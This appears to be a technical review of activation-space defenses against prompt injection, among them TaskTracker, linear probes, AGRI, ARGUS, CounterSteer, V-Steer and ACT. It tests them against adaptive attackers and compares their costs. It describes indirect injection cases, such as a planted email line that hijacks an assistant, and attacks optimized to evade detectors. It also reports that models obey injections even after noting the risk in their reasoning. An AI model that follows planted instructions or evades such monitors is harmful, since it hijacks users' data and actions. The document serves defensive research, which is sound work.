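# Do activation-space defenses against prompt injection survive adaptive attackers?

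## Prompt injection, activations and what makes an attacker adaptive

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply. An attacker plants an instruction in the text the model reads, and the model follows it even though its user never gave it. Many defenses filter the text or retrain the model. Others work on the numbers the model computes between input and output, either checking them for signs of an attack or changing them so that the planted instruction has no effect. A defense that stops attacks already in circulation may still fail against someone who has studied it and designed an attack to defeat it.

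Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's mail. One message is a gardening newsletter whose sender has added a line near the bottom, asking any AI that processes it to close with a compliment to the editor. If the summary closes with the compliment, the injection worked. The user did not ask for the compliment and may never see the line that caused it. This compliment is harmless, but an assistant that can also send mail might respond to a similar line by forwarding a private message. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition with this setup. Each entry was one email to a simulated user, written to make the user's assistant send a message the user had not requested.

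This is *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in something the assistant will read rather than sending them to the assistant directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Whoever controls some of the data can therefore try to pass it off as an instruction. Attackers exploited a similar flaw in databases decades ago through SQL injection.

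People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections (Willison, 2024). In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its developer forbids, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) adds that jailbreaks mostly concern content harmful to the public, while injections hurt particular people, by stealing their data or deleting their files. A monitor inside the model can look for forbidden subject matter to detect jailbreaks, but an injected request for a compliment contains none. That request is an attack only because it is an instruction in text the model was supposed to summarize.

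### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, has 32 layers, and the much larger GLM-5.2 has 78. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now common account of how layers pass information on. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of the earlier layers. Parts of each layer, called attention heads, copy information from one token's stream into another's, which is how a line at the bottom of a newsletter can affect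 the summary. The list holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

The individual numbers in that list need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and the model would behave the same. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, which are fixed vectors in activation space that they take to stand for a concept, such as "treat this as an instruction". A common method is to run the model on texts that contain the concept and texts that lack it, then subtract one set of activations from the other. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods that use such directions to control a model's behavior. Researchers still dispute whether concepts lie along straight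 lines, and the survey lists clusters, circles and curved surfaces among the alternatives.

A two-dimensional example shows what a defense can do with a direction. Let the activation be h = (3, 4) and the instruction direction be d = (1, 0).

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to predict something. A linear probe computes a score z = w · h + b, where the weights w and the offset b are learned in training. With w = d and b = 0, the score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Computing the score doesn't change the activation. Whoever deploys the probe must still decide how high a score should raise an alarm and what happens then. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their later adaptation into safety monitors.

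**Steering** by subtracting 2d gives (3, 4) − (2, 0) = (1, 4). The shift is the same size whatever the activation was. A harmless token at (0, 4) would move to (−2, 4), even though it had no component along d to remove, which is one way steering can damage performance on ordinary tasks.

Erasing a direction d, or projecting it out, means subtracting the part of h that lies along d. For h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), this gives h − ((h · d)/(d · d)) d = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). A token at (7, 4) ends up at the same point, so the probe along d now reads 0 for both. The second coordinate is still 4, so if the model also uses it to decide what counts as an instruction, erasing d does not remove that information.

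These operations can also be combined. A *gated* defense steers, erases or issues a warning only when a detector fires, while an *always-on* defense makes the same change to all untrusted text. An attacker who evades the detector in a gated defense therefore only has to beat the unmodified model.

### What the attacker has

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's weights, can see its internal states, and can compute gradients, meaning how each internal value would shift with a small change in the input. At the second level, the attacker sees only scores, such as the probability of each possible next token. At the third, the attacker submits text and gets back only text or a pass/fail verdict. Nasr and colleagues call both the second and third levels black-box, but an attacker learns much more from scores than from a verdict,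 and the strict sense of the term covers only outputs. For an activation-space defense, white-box access has to include the defense as well, because an attacker who has the model's weights but not the probe cannot compute how a change of wording would move the probe's score.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. Participants in the email competition knew which defenses they faced but could not see what the assistant wrote. NIST uses *gray-box* for the many cases between full knowledge and none, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

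Researchers test defenses against an attacker who knows everything, even though real attackers often know very little. The habit comes from cryptography. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the rule to machine learning and says it is unreasonable to rely on keeping the defense algorithm secret, even when the attacker has no access to the model's internals. It also reasons that a defense that withstands a fully informed attacker will withstand an ignorant one, but not necessarily the reverse.

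*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) accepts that a defender may keep some things hidden, such as the model's weights, as long as the attacker in the test knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. A successful white-box attack on a mail assistant is weak evidence of how often an outsider with no feedback would succeed, but it does show that the defense relied on the outsider's lack of knowledge.

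The logical argument also has a practical limitation with language models. It applies to the best possible informed attacker, but a test can only use the best one available. Nasr and colleagues find that gradient-based attacks on text are still unreliable, and generally recommend attacks that work on the wording directly. A defense may therefore survive a gradient attack only because the attack was weak.

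### Three tests that share the word "robust"

In a *static* test, the weakest kind, the evaluator takes a list of known injections, written without regard to the defense, and counts how many get through. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that several standard defenses were designed and tested against fixed sets of handmade attacks. A good result shows that the defense handles those attacks and perhaps similar ones.

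A stronger test lets the attacker adapt to the defended system's behavior by trying an attack, looking at the response, revising the attack and trying again. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that did this for hundreds of rounds. Across nine configurations and more than 20,000 attempts to extract embedded secrets, every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was ordinary program code that checked replies before delivery.

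The third test targets the defense's *own signal*. The attacker's search uses the number the defense computes, such as a probe's score, and tries to lower it. This test matters most for an activation-based defense, which relies on that number tracking something an attacker cannot easily disguise. The test can overlap with behavioral search. For example, Nasr and colleagues gave their search the confidence scores of several text-based detectors, but not their gradients.

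Papers use "adaptive" for more than one of these. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes keep working under adaptive attacks, separating attacked from clean inputs almost perfectly on both models tested. But the search behind the main attack kept the candidates that hijacked the model and, as described, did not select for a low probe score. The result is good evidence that probes can detect injections strong enough to hijack these models when the attacker isn't trying to evade the probes, but it leaves open whether they can detect injections designed to evade them.

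*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested Attention Tracker, a detector that measures whether the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to an injected one. On one benchmark, the detector missed none of the attacks built from a standard recipe, but it missed 66 percent when an optimizer with access to the model also targeted the detector's score. The second figure comes from about 50 cases and a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but it is hard to dispute that the miss rate rose.

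### Past the detector and still in control

To succeed against a detector, an attacker must write text that evades it and still hijacks the model.

Whether the two jobs conflict depends on what the detector measures. In the earlier example, h = (3, 4), so a probe along d with its alarm threshold set at 2 catches the message. To evade the probe, the attacker needs a wording that brings the first number below 2. If the model obeys the message because of that first number, the new wording also weakens the attack. If the model obeys because of the second number, the attacker can lower the first without weakening the attack.

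The evidence so far is mixed on whether evading a detector makes an attack less effective. In the main phase of the email competition, the assistant made the tool call in about 34,000 of 183,000 detected submissions (19 percent), compared with 4 percent of the 180,000 that escaped detection. Abdelnabi and colleagues read this as a trade-off between evading the detector and hijacking the model, which is consistent with blunt commands doing more to both steer the model and trigger the detector. However, the figures pool several detectors and two models, and they reflect the attacks people submitted, not the best they could have found. When Jia and colleagues used an optimizer against Attention Tracker, they found no such trade-off, as every input that evaded the detector also made the model produce the attacker's answer.

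A defense that applies steering or erasure to every input has no detector to evade, so the attacker only has to find wording that still works on the altered model.

### What the numbers count

*Attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, and each study defines attempts and goals differently. In the email competition, an attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the message, no active detector flagged it, and the assistant called the mail tool with the right address and content. In the main phase, 3,018 of 370,724 submissions (0.8 percent) succeeded. But entrants could try as often as they liked, and in one of the harder scenarios, with all the defenses combined, about one in six of the teams that tried succeeded. Because an attacker needs only one success, the rate per team is less misleading for most purposes than the rate per submission.

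Detectors need different measures, the *false positive rate* (the share of clean inputs a detector flags) and *recall* (the share of attacks it flags). Lowering the alarm threshold raises both, so recall means little without a fixed false positive rate. The competition's organizers set their thresholds to keep the false positive rate below 5 percent. At 5 percent, a mailbox that receives 200 clean messages a day would have ten false alarms a day.

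*AUROC*, often shortened to AUC, measures how well a detector separates attacked inputs from clean ones without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Dong and colleagues report 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models, on attacks, tasks and system instructions that were all absent from the probes' training data. A deployed detector, though, needs a threshold chosen before the attacks arrive. Jia and colleagues found that Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.00 on one benchmark but still missed 69 percent of the attacks in it because its threshold was in the wrong place.

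It also matters what the probe learned to distinguish. Dong and colleagues labeled an input positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the model obeyed it. A signal may track exposure to an attack better than obedience to it, or the reverse. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compared five ways of reading internal signals on two models. Methods trained to detect the presence of an injection, or concepts related to attacks, generally separated *failed* injections from clean text more strongly than successful ones. Methods based on attention shifts showed the opposite pattern. If that pattern holds, a probe trained to detect presence could have a good average score but perform worst on the injections that cause harm. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, a case study of one model. Their control tests could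 not establish that a probe with a near-perfect score was responding to malicious content rather than to other differences between the attacked and clean inputs.

The last measure is *benign utility*, how well the defended model does its ordinary work when nobody is attacking it. Here too, the choice of comparison can make a defense look better than it is. The developers of two retraining defenses had reported no loss of quality after comparing the models with and without the defense to an older reference model. Jia and colleagues tested the defended models on tasks with known answers, and they scored 0.54 and 0.48, compared with 0.65 for the original model.

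ASR is almost meaningless without a measure of benign utility. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0 percent, but it also does no useful work. Similarly, a detector that flags everything has 100 percent recall and a 100 percent false positive rate. PromptGuard, a text classifier that Jia and colleagues tested, came close to this on one benchmark, where it missed no attacks but flagged 89 percent of the clean data. Lost utility may also explain a result from the email competition, where almost every attack on the smaller model failed when one defense reformatted the incoming mail and the context was long. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could no longer make sense of its input.

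## How the defenses read, steer or retrain activations

Some activation-space defenses only read activations and flag suspected injections. Others edit activations while the model runs, or retrain the model so that injected text affects its activations less. Nearly all the results in this section come from static attacks.

### Reading activations

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) presents TaskTracker, a detector that measures how a model's activations change when it reads external text. TaskTracker doesn't rely on a definition of what an instruction looks like, because instructions have no fixed grammar and one model may obey a sentence that another ignores.

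TaskTracker runs the model once on the user's task alone, such as summarizing the morning's mail, and once on the task together with the retrieved text. Both times it records the activation of the last token in the input, and then it subtracts:

Δ = h(task + outside text) − h(task)

Suppose the activation is (1, 4) when the model has read only the user's task. Adding an ordinary newsletter might move it to (1, 6), a change Δ of (0, 2). If the same newsletter contains a planted request, the activation might move to (4, 6) instead, making Δ (3, 2). A linear probe on Δ can learn that a large first number indicates an injection, whatever the user asked for.

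Both inputs sit inside a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, though the model never writes the list. The template is meant to make the current task easier to read from the last token, but further tests suggested that the method may work without it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained their probes only on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested them on malicious instructions and jailbreaks. On six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the best linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99. Scores were lower at the earliest layer, ranging from 0.62 to 0.83, but exceeded 0.95 by layer 7.

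A probe like this might only be detecting an abrupt change of topic. To check, Abdelnabi and colleagues injected questions about the same paragraph the user had asked about, and compared them with clean texts that worked the same questions into ordinary prose. On the smallest model, probes at layers 0 and 7 barely distinguished the two (0.62 and 0.58), but probes from layer 15 onward scored about 0.99. At least in those later layers, the probes were responding to whether the text addressed the model rather than to the topic.

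The scores fell on a private collection of about 13,000 harder examples, with long documents, code and subtler wording. Without retraining, TaskTracker scored 0.934, below the 0.959 of a commercial text classifier trained on similar data. Retraining raised TaskTracker's score to 0.989. The near-perfect scores therefore depend somewhat on how closely the test data resembles the training data, although the probe detects new kinds of payload well.

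TaskTracker leaves the model unchanged, so its cost to ordinary work comes from the extra computation and from false alarms.

The probes of Dong and colleagues skip the comparison. They read one activation, at the point where the assistant's turn begins and before it has written anything, and convert it into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The training data are records of agents, which are models that work on a task over several turns by calling tools such as a mailbox or a calendar. The records come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, messaging, banking and travel tasks and places injections in the tools' outputs.

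The probes all scored above 0.93 on unseen attacks, and high scores required little training data. A probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.909 with 256 examples, and a probe for GLM-5.2 reached 0.944 after training on a single combination of attack, task suite and system instruction. Random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The best layer varied widely, from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. Dong and colleagues picked each model's best layer by its score on the held-out data, so the main scores are probably slightly too high.

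They also address the worry, raised in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, that such probes learn accidental differences between attacked and clean inputs. With few examples, their probe did much better on its training data than on held-out data, as one would expect if it relied on shortcuts. The gap narrowed as the training set grew. The Qwen3-8B probe also scored 0.965 on about 15,000 decision points from two other benchmarks, which is better evidence against the worry. This result rules out a quirk of AgentDojo as the explanation, though not a shortcut common to all three benchmarks.

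Like these probes, TaskTracker responds more to whether the model has read an injection than to whether it obeys. The activation distances it measures were about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task. By contrast, *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector called BASIS that trains probes to separate injections that would succeed from those the model would resist, and refuses only the ones that would succeed. This should prevent some needless refusals, but the probes then have to predict the model's behavior as well as recognize an attack.

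### Acting when a probe fires

A model's activations can clearly signal an injection even when the model obeys it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly detected an injection. Two kinds of failure were common: the model never mentioned the risk in its written reasoning, or it recognized the risk there and went ahead anyway. The signal does not seem to come from safety training, since probes scored 0.964 and 0.945 on two Qwen models that had not yet had any assistant training.

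Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention (AGRI) uses a probe to decide when to intervene in the model's reasoning. At each turn, the probe computes a probability while the model processes the input. If the probability exceeds 0.5, AGRI inserts a short warning about injected instructions (a *reasoning prefill*) at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there. AGRI keeps inserting the warning for the next three turns in case the injection takes effect later. It reads activations but does not edit them.

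On the hardest AgentDojo settings from the banking and travel suites, AGRI reduced attack success on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6 percent to 0, while success on clean tasks fell from 92.4 to 89.7 percent. This is weak evidence for the probe, because attaching a plain reminder to every tool result cut attack success on the same model to 0.1 percent, with 89.0 percent of clean tasks completed. AGRI's advantage is clearer on Qwen3-8B, where 47.2 percent of attacks succeeded without a defense, 18.2 percent with the reminder and 2.9 percent with AGRI.

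The gate mostly preserves performance on clean tasks. Inserting the warning at every turn stopped about as many attacks as using the gate, but on the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, it cut success on clean tasks from 50.7 to 29.2 percent. With the gate, success was 50.0 percent.

AGRI reduced clean-task performance more in an outside test. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, rebuilt AGRI from its published description and ran it on gpt-oss-20b, where it kept only 78 percent of the undefended model's clean-task performance. The inserted warnings led the agent to reread material so often that its context grew about tenfold. Dong and colleagues had measured a drop from 70.6 to 66.8 percent on the same model, which means AGRI kept about 95 percent of the undefended performance. The tasks and software differed, and Russinovich was comparing AGRI with his own defense, so neither figure is clearly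 the right one.

*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) edits activations when its detector flags an injection. It is built for models that take images, video or audio, where an injection may be text in a picture or a voice in a recording. Lu, Zeng and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish a model answering the user's instruction from a model answering the injected one. The probe divides activation space with a flat boundary, w · h + b = 0, where h is the activation. The weight vector w is the boundary's *normal*, meaning it is perpendicular to the boundary. It points toward the attacker's side, so moving an activation against w takes it toward the user's side.

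Many directions cross that boundary. Lu and colleagues trained more probes at right angles to the original one, and in every medium at least two exceeded 95 percent accuracy. Because some directions that stop the attack also make the model's answers worse, ARGUS uses the mixture of several directions that makes the correct answer to the user's question most likely.

ARGUS steers the first generated token by a fixed amount. For later tokens it calculates the smallest push that will do, subtracting αw from the activation, where

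α = max(0, (w · h + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

and τ is a safety margin. With h = (3, 4), w = (1, 0), b = 0 and τ = 1, α is 4 and the activation moves to (−1, 4), one unit past the boundary. An activation at (−2, 4) is already far enough on the user's side, so α is 0 and nothing changes. This avoids much of the damage that a fixed push does to tokens that never needed it.

When the reply is complete, another probe checks whether the model still appears to be following the injection. If so, ARGUS replaces the reply with a refusal.

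On images, ARGUS reduced the share of cases in which the model carried out the injected instruction from 25.1 to 0.1 percent. Without the final check, 4.3 percent of the image attacks succeeded. Accuracy on the user's question under attack rose from 30.9 to 46.3 percent, close to the 49.6 percent on clean images. Video and audio showed the same pattern. ARGUS did not reduce performance on clean inputs in any of the three media, because its detector almost never fired on them.

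The detector's perfect score on clean inputs comes from an easy test. The test set used one standard trigger and one kind of injected request, and each input contained a single user instruction and at most one injection. The detector may well make more errors on a screenshot of a busy inbox, full of harmless text addressed to someone.

ICON, another defense for agents, also acts only after a probe flags a possible injection, but it then masks part of the model's attention. Russinovich could not include it in his comparison because its developers had not released its code.

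### Steering every tool result

CounterSteer, Russinovich's own defense, subtracts the same vector from every token of every tool result, whether or not the result contains an injection, so it needs no detector. It requires only the start and end positions of the tool output, which the software running the model already tracks.

Most of the work goes into finding the vector. Russinovich repeats five steps for each model:

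1. **Collect contrasts.** Run the model on episodes that differ only in a few controlled ways, such as how much authority the injected instruction claims and whether the surrounding text grants it any. Average the activations over the injected words, and subtract the average of closely matched episodes so that the topic cannot pass for obedience.
2. **Compute a direction.** At each layer, take the mean activation in episodes where the model followed the injection and subtract the mean in episodes where it resisted.
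3. **Screen the candidates.** Check that separate parts of the data produce similar directions, and that the direction still distinguishes the two outcomes for a level of claimed authority left out of the fitting.
4. **Test for cause and effect.** Subtracting the direction must make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it must make the model follow more. In both cases the model must keep acting on its tasks.
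5. **Refit and deploy.** Fit the direction again on the full set of samples, keeping one level of claimed authority out, and choose a strength that leaves the model able to work.

The fourth step is the most important because a direction can detect attacks without controlling the response to them. Some directions that passed screening separated attacks cleanly but had no effect on behavior when Russinovich steered along them. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the chosen direction raised the share of injections the model followed from 13.5 to 55.8 percent. He could not run this half of the test on Gemma-4-31B because the model already followed every injection in the sample.

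Once deployed, CounterSteer replaces each tool-result activation h with

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

where d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula subtracts a fixed amount of d and then stretches or shrinks the result back to its original length. Take h = (3, 4), which has length 5, with d = (1, 0) and ασ = 2. Subtracting gives (1, 4), and restoring the length gives about (1.21, 4.85). The edit has turned the activation away from d without making it larger or smaller.

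Here σ is the usual standard deviation of activations along d, and α is the number of standard deviations to subtract. On gpt-oss-20b, α is about 8, and the edit applies at layers 12, 16 and 20. This is a very large shift, and it affects harmless tokens as much as injected ones. CounterSteer edits activations only while the model processes its input, but the tokens it then generates still draw on those edited activations through attention.

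Russinovich tested five models on the same 180 AgentDojo attack cases. The last column gives performance on clean tasks as a share of the undefended model's.

| Model | Compromised without defense | Compromised with CounterSteer | Clean-task performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
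| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

With CounterSteer, no attack on gpt-oss-20b succeeded in the 141 cases where the user had not told the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved material, compared with 39 percent without a defense. Some attacks still succeeded where the user had given that permission, but these are hard to blame on CounterSteer, since an agent that ignored the document would also be ignoring its user.

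In Russinovich's single-turn tests, most of the remaining compromises on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B changed a detail of an action the user wanted, such as one argument of a legitimate tool call, rather than making the agent take a new action.

The figures for clean tasks need some qualification. The 94.4 percent for gpt-oss-20b comes from runs, both defended and undefended, in which Russinovich converted unusual spaces and dashes in the output to plain ones. Without the conversion, it is 85.2 percent. The unusual characters make little difference to a person reading the answer, but a program that expects exact characters might fail on them. Llama-3.1-8B kept 100 percent of its clean-task performance, but it solved only 13 to 15 of 56 tasks to begin with. GLM-4.5-Air lost nothing on AgentDojo but kept only 78.8 percent on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with open-ended tasks, where CounterSteer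 reduced the model's compromise rate from 15.6 to 6.7 percent.

### The cost of reasoning over steered text

An agent that only copies a date out of an email can tolerate more damage to its activations than one that has to think about the email's contents. Russinovich measured the damage by placing standard test questions inside steered text, using the steering strength deployed on gpt-oss-20b. Performance on grade-school math problems did not change, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points, and performance on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, fell by 15.2 points.

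Some of the IFEval loss may show the defense working as intended, since the test consists of instructions and CounterSteer is designed to stop the model from following instructions in that position. This doesn't explain the multiple-choice loss. When an agent compares products or weighs evidence from several web pages, its task is much closer to the multiple-choice test than to copying out a date.

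Summaries of clean web pages also got worse. An automated judge rated many of them as not equivalent to the undefended model's summaries, but it often gave the same rating when the undefended model answered the same prompt again. Russinovich estimates that steering accounts for at least 7 to 9 percentage points of the loss, and reading the summaries by hand confirmed that some had lost facts.

A more precise direction might not help much. Two random vectors of the same size did more damage to clean AgentDojo tasks than the fitted vector, so much of the damage seems to come from pushing activations that far in any direction. A smaller push would do less damage but also stop fewer attacks. On gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich found no steering strength that both clearly reduced compromises and kept more than 95 percent of clean-task performance.

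### Editing the model's cache

A model stores a *key* and a *value* in every attention head for each token it has processed. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they copy from it. A defense can also intervene in this store, called the KV cache, after the model has read the untrusted text.

CachePrune uses attribution to find and remove the parts of the cache that lead the model to treat data as instructions. Russinovich wrote his own version because no public one existed. On gpt-oss-20b, his version reduced the AgentDojo compromise rate from 48.3 to 21.6 percent and kept 88.7 percent of clean-task performance. In the same comparisons, CounterSteer had a compromise rate of 9.1 percent and kept 90.6 percent of clean-task performance.

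Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, describe V-Steer, which rescales cached values without removing them. It starts from two marked passages that conflict, one with higher priority than the other. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of values,

o = Σ aₜvₜ

where aₜ is the attention paid to token t and vₜ is its value. For each head, V-Steer calculates how much each passage contributes to the model's most likely first output token. If the lower-priority passage contributes more by some margin, V-Steer multiplies its values by a number below 1 and the values of the higher-priority passage by a number above 1.

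Suppose an attention head's weights are 0.2 for a system instruction and 0.6 for a conflicting user instruction. If V-Steer doubles the system instruction's values and halves the user instruction's, the effect is the same as changing the weights to 0.4 and 0.3, so the system instruction counts for more. The contributions of all other tokens stay the same. Changing the weights directly would alter those contributions too, because attention weights must add up to 1. It can also slow generation by a factor of up to 2.4, whereas V-Steer adds a single calculation before the reply begins.

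When the system prompt and the user asked for incompatible things, such as answers in different languages, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 6.8 percent of the time. V-Steer raised this to 83.5 percent. On a related set of prompts, the 70-billion-parameter version went from 4.9 to 92.0 percent. These are large improvements, but the conflicts were obvious and the conflicting passages were already identified for V-Steer. The tests did not require finding one hostile line in a long tool result.

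V-Steer looks only at the first output token, which could also be a weakness with models that reason before they answer, because the opening words of a reasoning trace often don't indicate which instruction the model will follow. Russinovich found this problem with CachePrune, which measures its signal at the same point. On the samples he used for fitting, the signal at the first token was exactly zero, and the model's behavior first diverged 4 to 36 tokens into its reasoning.

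### Retraining the representation

Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches a model to arrive at the same internal state with or without an injection. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2025 to make models less sycophantic and harder to jailbreak, and Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, adapted it to prompt injection. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a version that contains an injection. ACT minimizes

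L = Σ ‖h_new(injected prompt) − h_old(clean prompt)‖²

summed over every layer and a small set of tokens. The old activations come from a frozen copy of the original model, so only the new model's activations can move. If the clean prompt gives (0, 4) and the injected one gives (3, 4), that token adds 9 to the loss, and training adjusts the weights to bring the second activation closer to (0, 4).

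The two prompts contain different text, so ACT compares activations only at the tokens they share at the end. These are usually about six formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. ACT therefore shapes the state from which the model begins its reply, but the injection stays in the context, where later tokens can still attend to it. To protect ordinary performance, Shah and colleagues also apply the loss to harmless prompts with no injection.

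ACT was compared with a method that trains the model's output, teaching it to give the same reasoning and answer when the prompt contains an injection as it gives without one. ACT doesn't need written answers to learn from, which makes training simpler for models that produce thousands of words of reasoning.

On Qwen3-8B, ACT cut the success rates of static attacks on three single-turn benchmarks from between 45 and 74 percent to below 3 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 80.3 to 76.8 percent, but its accuracy on clean classification tasks barely changed.

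The results on gpt-oss-20b were much worse. With ACT, attacks still succeeded 29.6, 39.3 and 21.7 percent of the time on the three benchmarks, and clean classification accuracy fell from 88.8 to 72.1 percent. With output training, attacks succeeded 4.4, 27.6 and 14.7 percent of the time, and clean accuracy was 86.0 percent. Output training was therefore the better defense for this model on these measures, but ACT did better when Shah and colleagues trained an attacker against each defended version. None of these tests involved an agent using tools.

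Shah and colleagues also examined what ACT had changed in models they trained to resist jailbreaks. On Qwen3-8B, much of the change amounted to a shift in one direction. Adding that direction to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model largely undid the defense. The pattern was clear in two Qwen models but only partial in the other three models, so retraining may act as built-in steering in some models but not all.

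Shah and colleagues describe circuit breakers, a jailbreak defense from 2024, as retraining the model on a curated set of harmful requests so that their activations move into a subspace orthogonal, or at right angles, to the one they would otherwise have occupied. The model can then no longer process the request normally. This works only for content the developers can recognize as harmful in advance, and an injected request need not contain any such content.

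ASIDE separates text by where it came from. It rotates the embeddings of data tokens, the vectors that represent them when they enter the model, into an orthogonal subspace. In two dimensions, a quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which has the same length but is at right angles to the original. The word "forward" in an email then enters the model as a different vector from "forward" in the user's request. Russinovich considers ASIDE the closest training-based relative of CounterSteer, since both give untrusted text a different representation without judging whether it is an attack.

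A mark made only at the input might lose its effect as the text passes through dozens of layers. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore repeat it at every layer. Their method, AIR, assigns each token a privilege level: one for instructions, one for data and one for the model's own replies. At layer j, a token with privilege level k receives a learned vector:

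x′ = x + Sⱼ[k]

Sⱼ is a table with one vector per level. The tables add about 400,000 parameters to Llama-3.1-8B's 8 billion. The model then trains on examples containing injections to learn what the marks mean.

AIR and CounterSteer both add a fixed vector to the activations of untrusted tokens. CounterSteer has to find a vector that works in a model that wasn't trained to use it, whereas AIR trains the vector and the model together. Joint training should allow a gentler change to the activations, but it requires access to the training process.

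Static tests could not show whether repeating the mark helps. Kariyappa and Suh compared AIR with models that mark untrusted text only at the input, using either special delimiter tokens or an added vector. All four kinds of static attack succeeded at most 1 percent of the time against every version. But these attacks were too weak to test the defenses well, since they succeeded at most 3.8 percent of the time even on models with no defense. The methods differed clearly only against attacks optimized with gradients.

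AIR usually had little effect on ordinary work. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate correct answers, where quality fell by 4.2 percent. Models trained on preferences between good and bad answers more reliably followed legitimate instructions and ignored injected ones.

### What the defender must control

Almost all of these defenses need access to the model's internals, which a company using someone else's model through an API does not have. *DriftNet*, which detects injections from an agent's logs alone, lists this as a drawback of every internal-state detector it reviews. Dong and colleagues found a partial workaround for detection. They ran Qwen3-8B over the records of agents built on other models, and its probe detected injections about as well as the probes made for those models. A company could therefore monitor a closed model with a small open one, though the probe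 would read how the small model represents the text, not how the closed model will respond to it.

Steering has to edit activations inside the model that acts, so it can't be done on a separate model. Several defenses also rely on software that reliably labels which text came from the user and which came from outside. CounterSteer, for example, does not protect against injected instructions in a web page that the user pastes into the chat, because the pasted text counts as the user's.

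| Defense | What it reads or changes | Gated by a detector? | Weights change? | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | Reads the change in activations after outside text | It is a detector | No | Read access to activations; the boundary between task and outside text |
| Dong and colleagues' probes | Read activations just before the reply | They are detectors | No | Read access to activations, in the agent's model or a small open one |
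| AGRI | Reads activations; inserts a warning into the reasoning | Yes | No | Read access to activations; control over the start of the reasoning |
| ARGUS | Reads and shifts activations as the model replies | Yes | No | Read and write access to activations |
| ICON | Reads activations; masks attention | Yes | No | Read access to activations; control over attention |
| CounterSteer | Shifts activations of all tool-result tokens | No | No | Write access to activations; boundaries of tool results |
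| CachePrune | Removes parts of the KV cache | No, but uses attribution to choose what to remove | No | Access to the model's internals and cache |
| V-Steer | Rescales cached values | No overall detector; a comparison in each attention head | No | Access to attention and cache; labels for the conflicting passages |
| ACT | Trains the state before the reply to match a clean prompt | No | Yes | Weights; pairs of clean and injected prompts |
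| Circuit breakers | Train activations on harmful requests into an orthogonal subspace | No | Yes | Weights; a set of harmful requests |
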